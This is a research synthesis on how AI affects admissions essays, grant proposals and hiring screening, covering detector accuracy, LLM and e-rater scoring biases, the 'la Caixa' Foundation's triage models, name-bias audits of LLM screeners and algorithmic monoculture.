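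Even the remaining gap of 1.5 may not be an effect of AI. Adjusting for what the researchers could measure removed four fifths of the original gap, so a modest unmeasured difference might account for the rest. For example, an applicant who doesn't much want to attend may be more likely to have a chatbot write her essays, and her lack of interest could show in ways that no score captures. LLMs also extracted many of the 400 measures from transcripts and letters, and any errors they made would leave the adjustment incomplete.

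Detector errors probably bias the estimate in the other direction. If GPTZero misses some AI-written essays, the applicants who submitted them end up in the comparison group, and the two groups look more alike than they are. The estimate also covers only AI use that a detector can recognise, so it is weak evidence about applicants who rework a draft until neither software nor a reader would notice.

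Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, found a similar pattern in 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024. They estimated how much of each essay's wording resembled an LLM's. The average estimate was 3% to 5% before ChatGPT, which must be almost entirely error. In the 2023–24 cycle it reached about 8% for most applicants and 10% for those whose application fee the university had waived because of low income. Among applicants with similar credentials, an estimate of 13% was associated with 11% lower odds of admission for applicants without a fee waiver and 22% lower odds for those with one.

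The chance of success falls by between two and three percentage points in both groups, even though the penalty sounds twice as large for poorer applicants, because they had much lower odds to begin with. In that cycle, 26.3% of the richer group and 12.3% of the poorer group got an offer or a place on the waiting list. Lee and colleagues had no record of who really used AI either, so the same doubts about cause apply.

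### Whether admissions staff can spot AI writing

People made the decisions in Isley and colleagues' data, and the admissions office didn't run any AI detector. If applicants lost places because they used AI, readers must have noticed the AI use. To test whether they could detect it, the researchers gave the five admissions officers 100 essays from applicants with similar profiles in 2023 and 2024. Half of the essays were AI-written. The officers used six-point scales to rate each essay's quality and the likelihood that AI had written it. One officer rated only 60 essays.

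The researchers summarised the officers' accuracy with a measure called the AUC (area under the curve). Take one AI-written essay and one human essay at random, and let $S_{AI}$ and $S_H$ be the suspicion ratings they received. Then

$$\text{AUC}=P(S_{AI}>S_H)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{AI}=S_H).$$

The five admissions officers scored 0.70 at detecting AI-written essays, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. This means they rated an AI-written essay as more suspicious than a human-written one about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. They did better than the recruiters who couldn't tell which cover letters had been written with ChatGPT's help, perhaps because admissions officers read so many answers to the same question. But one of the five officers gave nearly every essay the same suspicion rating.

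An AUC of 0.70 still allows many false accusations. The reported results imply that the officers rated about 70% of the AI-written essays, and a third of the human ones, on the suspicious half of the scale. Half the essays in the experiment were AI-written, but GPTZero estimated the share in the 2024 applications at 22%. If the officers were equally suspicious of those applications, about six in ten of the essays they suspected were not mainly AI-written.

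Among essays the LLM marked equally, those more strongly suspected of being written with AI also got lower staff ratings, by about 0.12 points for each step up the suspicion scale, or 0.6 points from one end to the other. Once the researchers accounted for suspicion, whether AI had actually written the essay made no detectable difference to its rating. An applicant who happens to write like a chatbot would therefore probably lose as many points as one who used it.

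Some of the low ratings may have been fair. The LLM also gave low scores to the essays that staff considered very likely to be AI-written, though not as low as the staff did. Staff rated each essay's quality and its likelihood of being AI-written together, so they may have suspected AI because an essay was dull, rather than disliked the essay because they suspected AI.

### An LLM and the staff mark the same essays

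The LLM-based scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average ratings. This slightly overstates their agreement, because the researchers chose the weights to fit those same ratings. Even with rough agreement about which essays were good, the scoring system and the officers could differ in how they scored AI writing.

The same data allow a rough check of whether the LLM overrated AI-written essays. If it had, staff should have rated those essays lower than the LLM's marks predicted, even when they didn't suspect AI. The difference was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points on the six-point scale. GPT-5 mini therefore doesn't seem to have favoured AI writing much when it marked against a detailed rubric. The main difference between the staff and the LLM was that staff marked essays down when they suspected AI. If the programme had used the LLM instead of staff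 to score the essays, applicants would probably have kept the benefit of better grammar and avoided most of that penalty.

### Nonsense essays and older scoring software

Essay-scoring software is much older than LLMs. *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (2021) traces it to Project Essay Grade, which a researcher named Page developed in the early 1960s. It predicted an essay's score from surface features, without analyzing its meaning. A later and better-known program, e-rater, originally scored essays for a business school admissions test and a test of English as a foreign language. The testing company ETS also uses it for the GRE.

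Les Perelman, a critic of automated essay scoring, showed how poorly the software judged meaning by building a generator called BABEL. It turns three keywords into correctly spelled nonsense full of obscure words, such as "Society will always foretell time". According to *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020), Perelman showed in 2014 that the scoring program e-rater consistently gave BABEL's essays 5 or 6 out of 6.

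Neural scoring models still gave points to nonsense. In *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020), two of them gave an essay from the BABEL nonsense generator 22 and 18 out of 30. One of the two marked words like "legerdemain" down and common words like "demonstration" up, contrary to the common assumption that long words raised the scores. Padding an essay with rare words could therefore have lowered its score. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) also found no evidence that difficult words raise scores by themselves, although the models it tested gave credit for opening an essay with the claim that the world is flat.

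Current LLMs are much better at recognising nonsense, but in mid-2025 some chatbots still gave high scores to a resume full of absurd finance terms.

### How scoring software treats AI-written essays

LLMs now give applicants an easier way than BABEL to produce fluent text, and the text makes sense. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten LLMs write 2,000 essays on two GRE questions. Professional GRE raters and e-rater both scored the essays, and the human raters did not know that AI had written any of them.

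| Model that wrote the essays | Human raters (0 to 6) | e-rater (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 |

The software gave every model's essays higher average scores than the raters did. The gap was largest for the oldest Llama model, whose essays the raters thought very poor. Zhong and colleagues explain that e-rater measures things like grammar and organisation, while LLMs write almost flawless sentences that say little. On human essays, e-rater's scores agree well with raters' scores, presumably because people who write clean prose usually also have more to say. LLMs weaken that link, much as they weakened the link between tailored proposals and good work on Freelancer.com.

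E-rater isn't an LLM, and the evidence on LLM graders is thinner. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites 2025 research in which LLM-based scoring tended to rate GPT's text above human text. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that BERT and RoBERTa, two smaller and older language models, may also favour LLM essays because the text is familiar. These summaries don't establish whether the higher scores reflect bias or better essays.

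People can also prefer AI-written essays, especially when scoring with a rubric. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed marks that three Korean undergraduates gave to six school students' essays and 24 LLM essays. The LLMs averaged 71.8 out of 100 and the students 53.4. Nearly half of that gap came from two of the sixteen criteria, spelling and suitably formal language. The students' essays did best on original content, but the readers agreed poorly about creativity. The sample is tiny, and the readers had helped write the rubric after learning what distinguished the two kinds of essay. Still, a rubric that gives many points for correct spelling will favour AI writing whether a person or a program applies it.

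LLM graders may add to this by being stricter about errors. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that strong open-weight models agreed moderately well with people about essays' overall quality but often marked grammar more harshly. Having AI correct her grammar would then help an applicant more with an LLM grader than with a human one.

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) also compares human and LLM marks, but on coursework rather than admissions essays. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Measures of the language, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and length, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks (32% to 37% for each model alone), but only 11.1%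 of the variation in the human marks.

Human markers also responded to style, and gave longer and denser assignments a slightly larger boost than the models did. But the models gave nearly every assignment a mark close to 61 out of 100, so a boost of the same size was larger relative to the spread of their marks. When human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models put them only about 3 apart. The models also gave higher marks to assignments with more complex sentences, while sentence complexity made no detectable difference to the human marks. Some of the variation in human marks is probably random, and no measure of language could explain that part.

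As with resumes, how much style adds to a score compared with content matters to an applicant. Scoring with several models wouldn't make content count for more, because Corsi and colleagues found that the three models tended to make the same mistakes. The assignments were real coursework, and nobody rewrote them to change only the style, so the link between complex sentences and higher scores may partly reflect something else that raised the scores.

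### Which universities use machine readers

Virginia Tech is the clearest case of a university using AI to score admissions essays. Until 2025, two people scored each of the four short essays in an application, and a third read the essay if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Since the 2025–26 admissions cycle, one person and one AI model have scored each essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points (Virginia Tech, *FAQs*, 2025). The university says that the model only confirms the human reader's score and that people make every admission decision.

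Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that Virginia Tech's essay-scoring model learned from past applicants' essays and the university's rubric. The university had received 57,622 applications for about 7,000 places, and a person takes about two minutes to read an essay. Virginia Tech expects the model to save at least 8,000 hours.

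The two-point rule protects applicants when the model's score is far from the reader's. It offers less protection when both overrate a polished but empty essay, because their scores match and nobody rereads the essay. The rule may help an applicant whose reader suspects she used AI, since a mark far below the model's score triggers a second reading. If the model shared the tendency to give everyone middling marks, second readers would mostly see the best and worst essays. Training the model on past essays may have prevented this.

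The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill also uses software to evaluate essays. Its student newspaper reported in January 2025 that AI was evaluating applicants' grammar and writing style, and many applicants and parents objected. The university then updated its website. According to the site, AI programs provide "data points" about the main application essay and school transcripts, and trained people evaluate every application in full. Top Tier Admissions, an admissions consultancy, says the practice dates to 2019 and that each essay is scored from one to four.

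Other universities often named in the same news stories use AI differently. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) names the California Institute of Technology alongside Virginia Tech, but according to Gecker, Caltech uses AI to interview applicants on video about research projects they have submitted, and professors review the recordings. In late 2025, Stony Brook University was testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters, which could influence a reader even though the essay isn't scored. Georgia Tech uses its new tool to read transcripts.

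Other colleges may also use AI to read essays. Ruby Bhattacharya, who chairs the admission practices committee of the main American association of admissions counsellors, told Gecker that it is hard to know how many colleges use AI. Some colleges told Virginia Tech that they were interested but wanted to see how people reacted first. Applicants often don't know how colleges treat AI writing. Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income applicants and those whose parents didn't attend college, argues in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (2026) that admissions offices should disclose their policies on detecting AI.

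## Grant proposals written with AI and the use of AI to assess them

Many researchers now write grant proposals with LLMs, but only a few funders use AI to assess them. The best evidence that LLMs help applicants comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, which bars its reviewers from using AI to write critiques (NIH, *Apply Responsibly*, 2025). Some reviewers may ignore the ban. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) cites a report that peer reviewers often use AI against guidance. But as far as anyone knows, mostly people preferred the proposals written with LLMs, so the NIH evidence does not show that applicants win grants by pleasing a machine.

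### LLM use and success at two American agencies

Funders usually keep rejected proposals confidential, which makes it hard to study who wins. For *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained every proposal that two large American universities had sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) for projects due to start between 2021 and 2025. There were about 4,100 NIH proposals and 1,600 NSF proposals, including rejected and pending ones.

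They estimated LLM involvement from the abstracts. They first measured how often each word appears in abstracts from 2021, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the same abstracts and measured again. Suppose a word appears in a share $p$ of human sentences and a share $q$ of LLM sentences. If an LLM wrote or modified a share $\alpha$ of the sentences in a new text, the word should appear in a share

$$(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha\,q$$

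of them. If "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences, 9% of LLM sentences and 2% of the new ones, then $\alpha$ is one eighth, or 12.5%. The real method looks for the $\alpha$ that best fits many words at once.

Estimated AI use in the abstracts rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two clusters, one near zero and one around 10% to 15%. Two sentences make up 12.5% of a 16-sentence abstract, so the estimate for any one abstract is rough. It also may not reflect how the applicant wrote the rest of the proposal.

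Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same investigator, controlling for field, year and the amount requested. Suppose a biologist sends NIH two proposals, one with little sign of LLM use and one with a lot. If only the second is funded, her reputation and general ability can't be the reason, because they are the same for both.

NIH proposals with high LLM involvement (the 75th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement (the 25th percentile). If one proposal in five normally succeeds, that is a relative increase of a fifth. NSF proposals showed no significant difference. But there were fewer than half as many of them, so a modest effect could have gone undetected, and the two agencies may differ less than these results suggest.

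Proposals with more LLM involvement also resembled recently funded ones more closely. The researchers turned each abstract into an embedding and measured its distinctiveness as its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Among funded grants, moving from low to high LLM involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH. The similarity seems to come from the projects themselves rather than from LLM phrasing, because having an LLM rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed their distinctiveness. Proposing a project closer to what the agency recently funded is a kind of tailoring, even if the applicant didn't intend it.

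The NIH result may arise because NIH reviewers reward safe, feasible projects and LLMs help applicants present their work that way. Qian and colleagues suggest this explanation but call it speculative. It fits their finding that NIH grants with high LLM involvement led to about 5% more papers in the first year or two, with no detectable increase in highly cited ones. Improved readability is a less likely explanation, since abstracts with more LLM involvement scored as more complex on a standard readability formula.

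It is also possible that LLMs didn't help at all. Investigators may use them more for proposals that were already safe and close to the agency's priorities, or for rejected proposals they are revising in light of reviewers' comments, and both kinds might have done better anyway. Comparing each investigator's proposals with one another controls for lasting differences between people, but not for differences between one person's proposals. Results from two research-intensive universities may also not apply to the rest of the country.

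### Why funded abstracts can't show an advantage

In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) analysed far more grants, but only successful ones. The data cover 221,425 abstracts from NSF, NIH and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, from late 2017 to mid-2026. Naser counted uses of 68 words and phrases that LLMs tend to overuse.

| Funder | Abstracts | Markers per 100,000 words before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Increase |
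|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 96,020 | 275 | 417 | 52% |
| NIH | 80,496 | 267 | 339 | 27% |
| UKRI | 44,909 | 224 | 344 | 54% |

Abstracts and sentences stayed about the same length, so the shift is in word choice. Naser estimates that at least 4% to 8% of abstracts for NSF grants funded after ChatGPT's release had substantial LLM help, compared with 3% to 7% at UKRI and 1% to 4% at NIH. The estimates are based on the number of abstracts with unusually many markers.

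These figures show that people who used LLMs won grants, but not that LLMs helped them win. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and funds 200, and 80 of the winners used an LLM. The table shows how the chance of success depends on how many of the 800 unsuccessful applicants also used one.

| Losers who used an LLM | Success rate with an LLM | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 33% | 16% |
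| 320 | 20% | 20% |
| 480 | 14% | 27% |

The same 80 winners are consistent with a large advantage, no advantage or a large disadvantage. Winners may also use LLMs to edit their abstracts after the award, adding text that no reviewer saw.

By 2026 the marker rates at NSF and UKRI had fallen well below their peaks in 2024 and 2025, while the rate at NIH was still rising. Applicants to NSF and UKRI may be using LLMs less, or they may have learned to delete the telltale words, or newer models may use fewer of them. Naser's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

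### Promotional language

Human reviewers may also respond to enthusiastic wording. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) cites earlier research that linked promotional language in applications to funding success. The link may not be causal, since investigators with better results have more to promote.

LLMs could be adding this kind of language. In Qian and colleagues' data, the words that most distinguished LLM text were evaluative and elaborative. When the researchers removed promotional words from the detection method, their estimates of LLM use hardly changed, so the method detects more than promotional language. But the reviewers read the proposals with that language included, and it could be part of the reason those proposals did better.

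### More applications and fewer low scores

Much of funders' interest in AI comes from the number of applications they receive. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* covers a study of 12 funders in which applications had risen by an average of 57% since 2022. Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142%. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote about the study in *Nature*, caution that nobody can yet say how much of the increase is due to AI. At UKRI, applications rose by more than 80% in seven years, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, and that period began well before ChatGPT.

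Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5% of proposals for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships now score below the 70% quality threshold, down from about 20%. They argue that AI has separated a proposal's form from its scientific substance. The timing fits that explanation, but reviewers may also have become more generous, or applicants better. When most scores are high and close together, small differences between reviewers' tastes can decide who gets a grant.

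### Triage at the "la Caixa" Foundation

Funders that use AI mostly use it for jobs like matching proposals with suitable reviewers. The best-documented exception is the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, which uses it to help decide which proposals get a full review in its main biomedical programme. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works.

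The foundation trained three models on the full text of past proposals and the scores, from 1 to 8, that reviewers gave them. Each model sorts new proposals into a top, middle or bottom class. In 2023 the bottom class was for proposals expected to score below 5.54. The models are small language models that only classify text, so they can't follow a hidden instruction as a chatbot might.

If all three models put a proposal in the bottom class, two people who have served on the programme's earlier selection committees check only whether there is a reasonable doubt about rejecting it. If either of them has such a doubt, the proposal goes to full review with the rest. Otherwise, the foundation rejects it without full review.

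| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Rescued by a person | Rejected without full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The 2025 figures come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which summarizes a *Nature* news story. Of the 800 proposals in a round listed in "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call*, 78 were rejected this way.

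The 2022 trial is the most informative round because every proposal still got a full review. One of the 86 proposals that triage would have rejected went on to win a grant. Only about 5% of proposals succeed, so 86 chosen at random would have included about four winners. The triage seems to have done better than chance, though the numbers are small. The two people also voted to discard another eventual winner, which the models had not flagged. Since 2023 the foundation has been unable to count such mistakes because the proposals it rejects at this stage get no full review.

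Both missed winners were unlike the projects that normally succeed in the programme. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that the models may flag a proposal because it is unusually innovative or uses unfamiliar language, and they rely on human reviewers to rescue it. Retraining the models on each new round could make the problem worse, because the foundation expects to count proposals rejected in triage as examples of weak ones. If the process wrongly rejected an original proposal, the models would then learn to reject others like it.

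The human check seems to matter. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people followed a severely biased AI about 90% of the time, but the foundation's reviewers overruled the flag on more than a third of the flagged proposals in 2023 and 2025. This may be partly because the foundation tells them that rejecting a good proposal is a much worse mistake than sending a poor one to review. Even so, reviewers in the trial worried that knowing about the flag would influence them.

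Rejection at this stage now has more serious consequences. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues wanted applicants to be able to contest it, but the 2025 edition of "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation* allows no appeal. Those rules let rejected applicants try again the next year, but under the foundation's *2027 Call* (2026), the leader and principal investigators of a proposal rejected on content in the previous round can't lead a new one.

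### LLM scores beside expert scores

Two studies from 2026 tested whether LLMs could score proposals as experts do. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) used 2,267 British proposals from 2023 in the social sciences, engineering and physical sciences. Confidentiality rules required them to run the models inside UKRI's secure system, so they used six small and medium-sized models that anyone can download. They gave the models only the sections on the project's vision and approach.

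The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B. The average of its ten scores for each proposal had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the reviewers' average, but the reviewers hardly agreed with each other either.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with another | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B with one reviewer | 0.19 |
| One panel member with another | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B with one panel member | 0.14 |

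As with the resume ratings earlier, we can treat each correlation as a product if we assume that errors are unrelated. If each reviewer's scores correlate at $a$ with the opinion that reviewers share, then $a^2=0.24$ and $a$ is about 0.49. If the model's scores correlate at $b$ with that opinion, then $ab=0.19$ and $b$ is a little under 0.4. On this measure, the model is a little worse than a typical reviewer.

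The model compares much less well with the panel members, who make the final selection. But panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably makes them agree more than they would have independently. They also score only the proposals that survive the first stage, which are harder to tell apart.

Thelwall and colleagues report that someone using Gemma's scores to choose the better of two proposals would be correct 57% to 61% of the time, if the reviewers' average is right. They conclude that LLMs might help identify the weakest proposals or replace one of several reviewers, but shouldn't replace expert panels.

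Sandström and Thelwall used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. On average, the models' scores correlated at 0.22 with the experts'. The best result was 0.33, again from Gemma 3 27B. Where two expert panels had scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, but there were only 26 such applications, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

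Gemma did best when given only titles and summaries, and across the models, adding the full text made no clear difference. Sandström and Thelwall therefore describe the scores as guesses based on patterns, not real evaluations. A model that does no better when given the methods can't be checking them very carefully. If a funder used such a model to score proposals, applicants would have good reason to spend their time on the summary.

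The Swedish data also show why agreement with experts is an imperfect goal. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used the same applications to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. A model that matched those experts perfectly would have reproduced their bias. Neither of the 2026 studies tested reworded proposals while keeping the research the same, as some resume studies did, so they can't show how much an applicant could gain from better phrasing.

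### Funders' rules

Since 25 September 2025, NIH has refused to consider applications that are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are, but it allows limited help from AI. The boundary between the two is unclear, and the level of AI use that Qian and colleagues found in many abstracts, 10% to 15% of sentences, could fall on either side. Some universities have added their own checks. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires its investigators to certify that AI did not substantially develop any section.

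NIH also limits each investigator to six applications a year, counting new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions. Training and conference grants are exempt, and thesify, which sells AI writing tools to academics, reports that NIH's policy statement of March 2026 also exempts research education grants. UCSF counts applications by NIH funding round rather than submission date, so an application due in the autumn may count toward the next year's limit. The limit is easier to enforce than the rule on AI writing, because NIH can't reliably tell whether AI wrote an application.

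Other funders are more permissive. Skillen reports in *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* that NSF encourages applicants to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. The "la Caixa" Foundation's 2025 rules hold the project leader responsible for the proposal's content, whether or not AI helped produce it.

### Tailoring proposals to the machine

No funder seems to have documented applicants tailoring proposals to its AI. Thelwall and colleagues warn that applicants might start writing for AI instead of for experts, but they have no examples. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider whether someone could get a nonsensical proposal past their models. They aren't very worried, because the reviewers would then reject it and the only harm would be their wasted time.

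A mediocre proposal that borrows the language of past winners is more likely than a nonsensical one, and much harder to spot. Applicants were imitating successful proposals long before any funder used AI, and the foundation's models were trained on human reviewers' scores, so the same changes might raise a proposal's score with both the models and the reviewers. Most applicants also have little to gain by writing for the models. Triage removes about one proposal in ten, and of the 638 that got a full review in 2025, 34 won a grant. Researchers with a good but unusual idea have the strongest incentive, because they might need to make it sound more ordinary to ensure that an expert reads it in full.

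## Who gains, who loses and what the law covers

A writing tool can narrow the gap between two groups of applicants and still leave some people in each group worse off. Suppose native English speakers and second-language writers with equal qualifications apply for the same accounting jobs. A screener gives the native speakers' letters 70 points and the others 60. If they all used an LLM, their letters would score 76 and 74. If half of the native speakers and 80% of the second-language writers use one, the average gap falls from 10 points to less than 2.

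But a second-language writer who avoids LLMs still scores 60, now 16 points below a native speaker who uses one. A native speaker who avoids LLMs used to score higher than every second-language writer and now scores lower than most of them.

Researchers have measured only parts of this picture.

| Applicants | Measured | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker writers | Their letters improve most | Whether they get more jobs as a result |
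| Second-language writers | A 2021 writing tool improved their spelling more than native speakers' | Whether they get more jobs as a result |
| People who pay for tools | Paying members of Freelancer.com probably got more callbacks from its tool | Whether paid chatbots beat free ones |
| Users of the screener's own model | Little or no advantage over users of other LLMs | The effect in commercial products |
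| People who refuse AI | Models from 2023 and 2024 usually preferred LLM summaries to human ones | The effect on interviews and jobs |

Paying for a better chatbot may not help applicants much. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model from 2024, wrote the second most popular cover letters in the test of eleven models described earlier. On Freelancer.com, members paid for access to a tool that other workers on the site didn't have.

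Refusing AI can also help an applicant if the person reading the application is suspicious of AI writing. In the study of a public policy programme, a typical AI user's chance of admission in 2023 and 2024 was about 3.5 percentage points lower than that of a similar applicant who didn't use AI. If that gap was a penalty for using AI, and it still applied in 2025, it would have lowered the chance of admission by an average of 2.4 points for international applicants and 1.4 for domestic applicants. The effect would have differed even if readers treated every AI-written essay alike, because a larger share of international applicants sent one.

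### Names and demographic bias

Most tests of demographic bias in LLM screeners change the applicant's name and keep everything else the same. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of invented candidates for entry-level jobs in the US. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each candidate. The researchers compared men with women in the same way.

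The table shows some of the gaps in percentage points. A positive number favours White or male candidates.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by more than 1.6 points, the gap that an earlier field experiment found at 108 large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names the most, by 3.0 points.

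Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training caused it. That is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023 and didn't test the cause.

The average gap also understates how often a name mattered. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing the name changed the answer in 3,643 pairs (15%). About 2,180 of those changes favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so most of them cancelled out in the average, although each could mean a lost interview for an applicant.

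These results may not carry over to real screening. The models received only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, so they had few requirements to judge candidates against. Each candidate was also described in a list of facts without prose, so the study can't show how a name interacts with tailoring.

Other studies have found bias in opposite directions. Castleman and colleagues found that some models favoured Black and women candidates for jobs such as software engineering. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models often ranked candidates with White-associated names higher. An applicant who replaces her first name with an initial could therefore help her chances with one model and hurt them with another.

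In their own study, Nghiem and colleagues examined a less obvious problem, that a name can also change what a model writes about an applicant. Some employers' software gives recruiters a summary of each resume. The researchers gave each of a set of invented resumes eight names that suggested different combinations of race and gender, then had four 2024 models write nearly a million summaries. Three sentences of each summary reported the applicant's experience, and the fourth explained how well that experience fitted the job.

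The factual sentences barely changed with the applicant's name, but the fourth sentence sometimes did. For one chief executive job, Llama 3.1 8B credited the same applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name. A program that rates how strongly a sentence presents someone as taking charge gave these sentences 0.08 and 0.90 out of 1.

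To see whether this affected decisions, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score the candidates from 1 to 10, with 6 as the pass mark. If $k$ of a candidate's eight names pass, the share of pairs of names with different results is

$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}.$$

If only one of the eight names passes, for example, 7 of the 28 pairs (25%) disagree. The table gives the average disagreement when Gemma wrote the summaries.

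| What the judge read | GPT-4o mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Resume | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read resumes, some groups scored consistently higher than others. With only the fourth sentence, the differences between groups were negligible, but individual candidates' results depended more on their names. An audit that only compares group averages would miss this effect of names.

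The practical risk seems smaller for recruiters who get the whole summary, since GPT-4o mini was slightly more consistent with the summary than with the resume. Much of the variation is also random. Of the cases where a name changed the fourth sentence unusually strongly, 72% to 88% were also unstable when the model ran twice with the same name.

### When groups write differently on average

Tests that change only the applicant's name can't detect bias that arises because groups write differently. Suppose a screener adds $\lambda$ points for each unit of polish, and two equally qualified groups differ in average polish by $d$. Their average scores then differ by $\lambda d$, even if names are removed from the applications.

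Suppose this difference is 3 points, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the cut-off lets through half of the group with more polish, it lets through 38% of the other group, which is 0.76 times the first group's rate. If the job is competitive and the cut-off lets through only 10% of the first group, it lets through 5.7% of the second, or 0.57 times the rate. A small preference for polish can therefore have a large effect on a shortlist.

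Tailoring could narrow or even reverse this gap if the group with less polished writing uses LLMs more. It could also widen the gap if the screener or a later reader marks down that group's text for looking AI-written. Studies have measured how AI use differs between groups and how models respond to wording, but apparently not the combined effect on hiring.

### One model at many employers

Many employers buy software from the same few vendors, so an applicant's resume can be misread in the same way at several of them. Suppose each screener has a 30% chance of misreading our accountant's resume. If five employers use five unrelated screeners, the chance that all of them misread it is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. If all five use the same screener in the same way, the chance is 30%.

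The best measurements of this come from tests that didn't involve resumes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. The applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking. Software from the vendor pymetrics then recommended some of them, using models built for each job or sometimes shared between companies.

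The software turned down 42% of applications on average. If each application independently had a 42% chance of rejection, about 3% of people who applied to four jobs would be turned down for all of them, as would about 0.02% of people who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline and also found that many more people were rejected from every job they applied to than would be expected by chance.

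They contrast this with the earlier field experiment at 108 employers, where rejections overlapped about as much as chance would predict. But its researchers designed the resumes to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so unrelated recruiters would also tend to reject some of the same people. The contrast therefore doesn't show how much of the repeated rejection was due to the shared vendor.

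When Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 jobs to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that a shared algorithm needn't leave more people without work. Suppose three people compete for two jobs and both employers use the same ranking. The first employer hires its favourite, and the second can then hire the runner-up. One person misses out, just as one would if each employer used its own ranking. If the rankings are random, each person has a one in three chance of missing out either way.

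This is a good reply to the claim that shared software creates unemployment, but it doesn't remove the unfairness to someone the software misreads. If the accountant applies again next year, the same mistake could put her last again. Hedden and Raghavan accept the related objection that employers who share one algorithm lose the benefit of several independent judgements, unless that algorithm combines several others.

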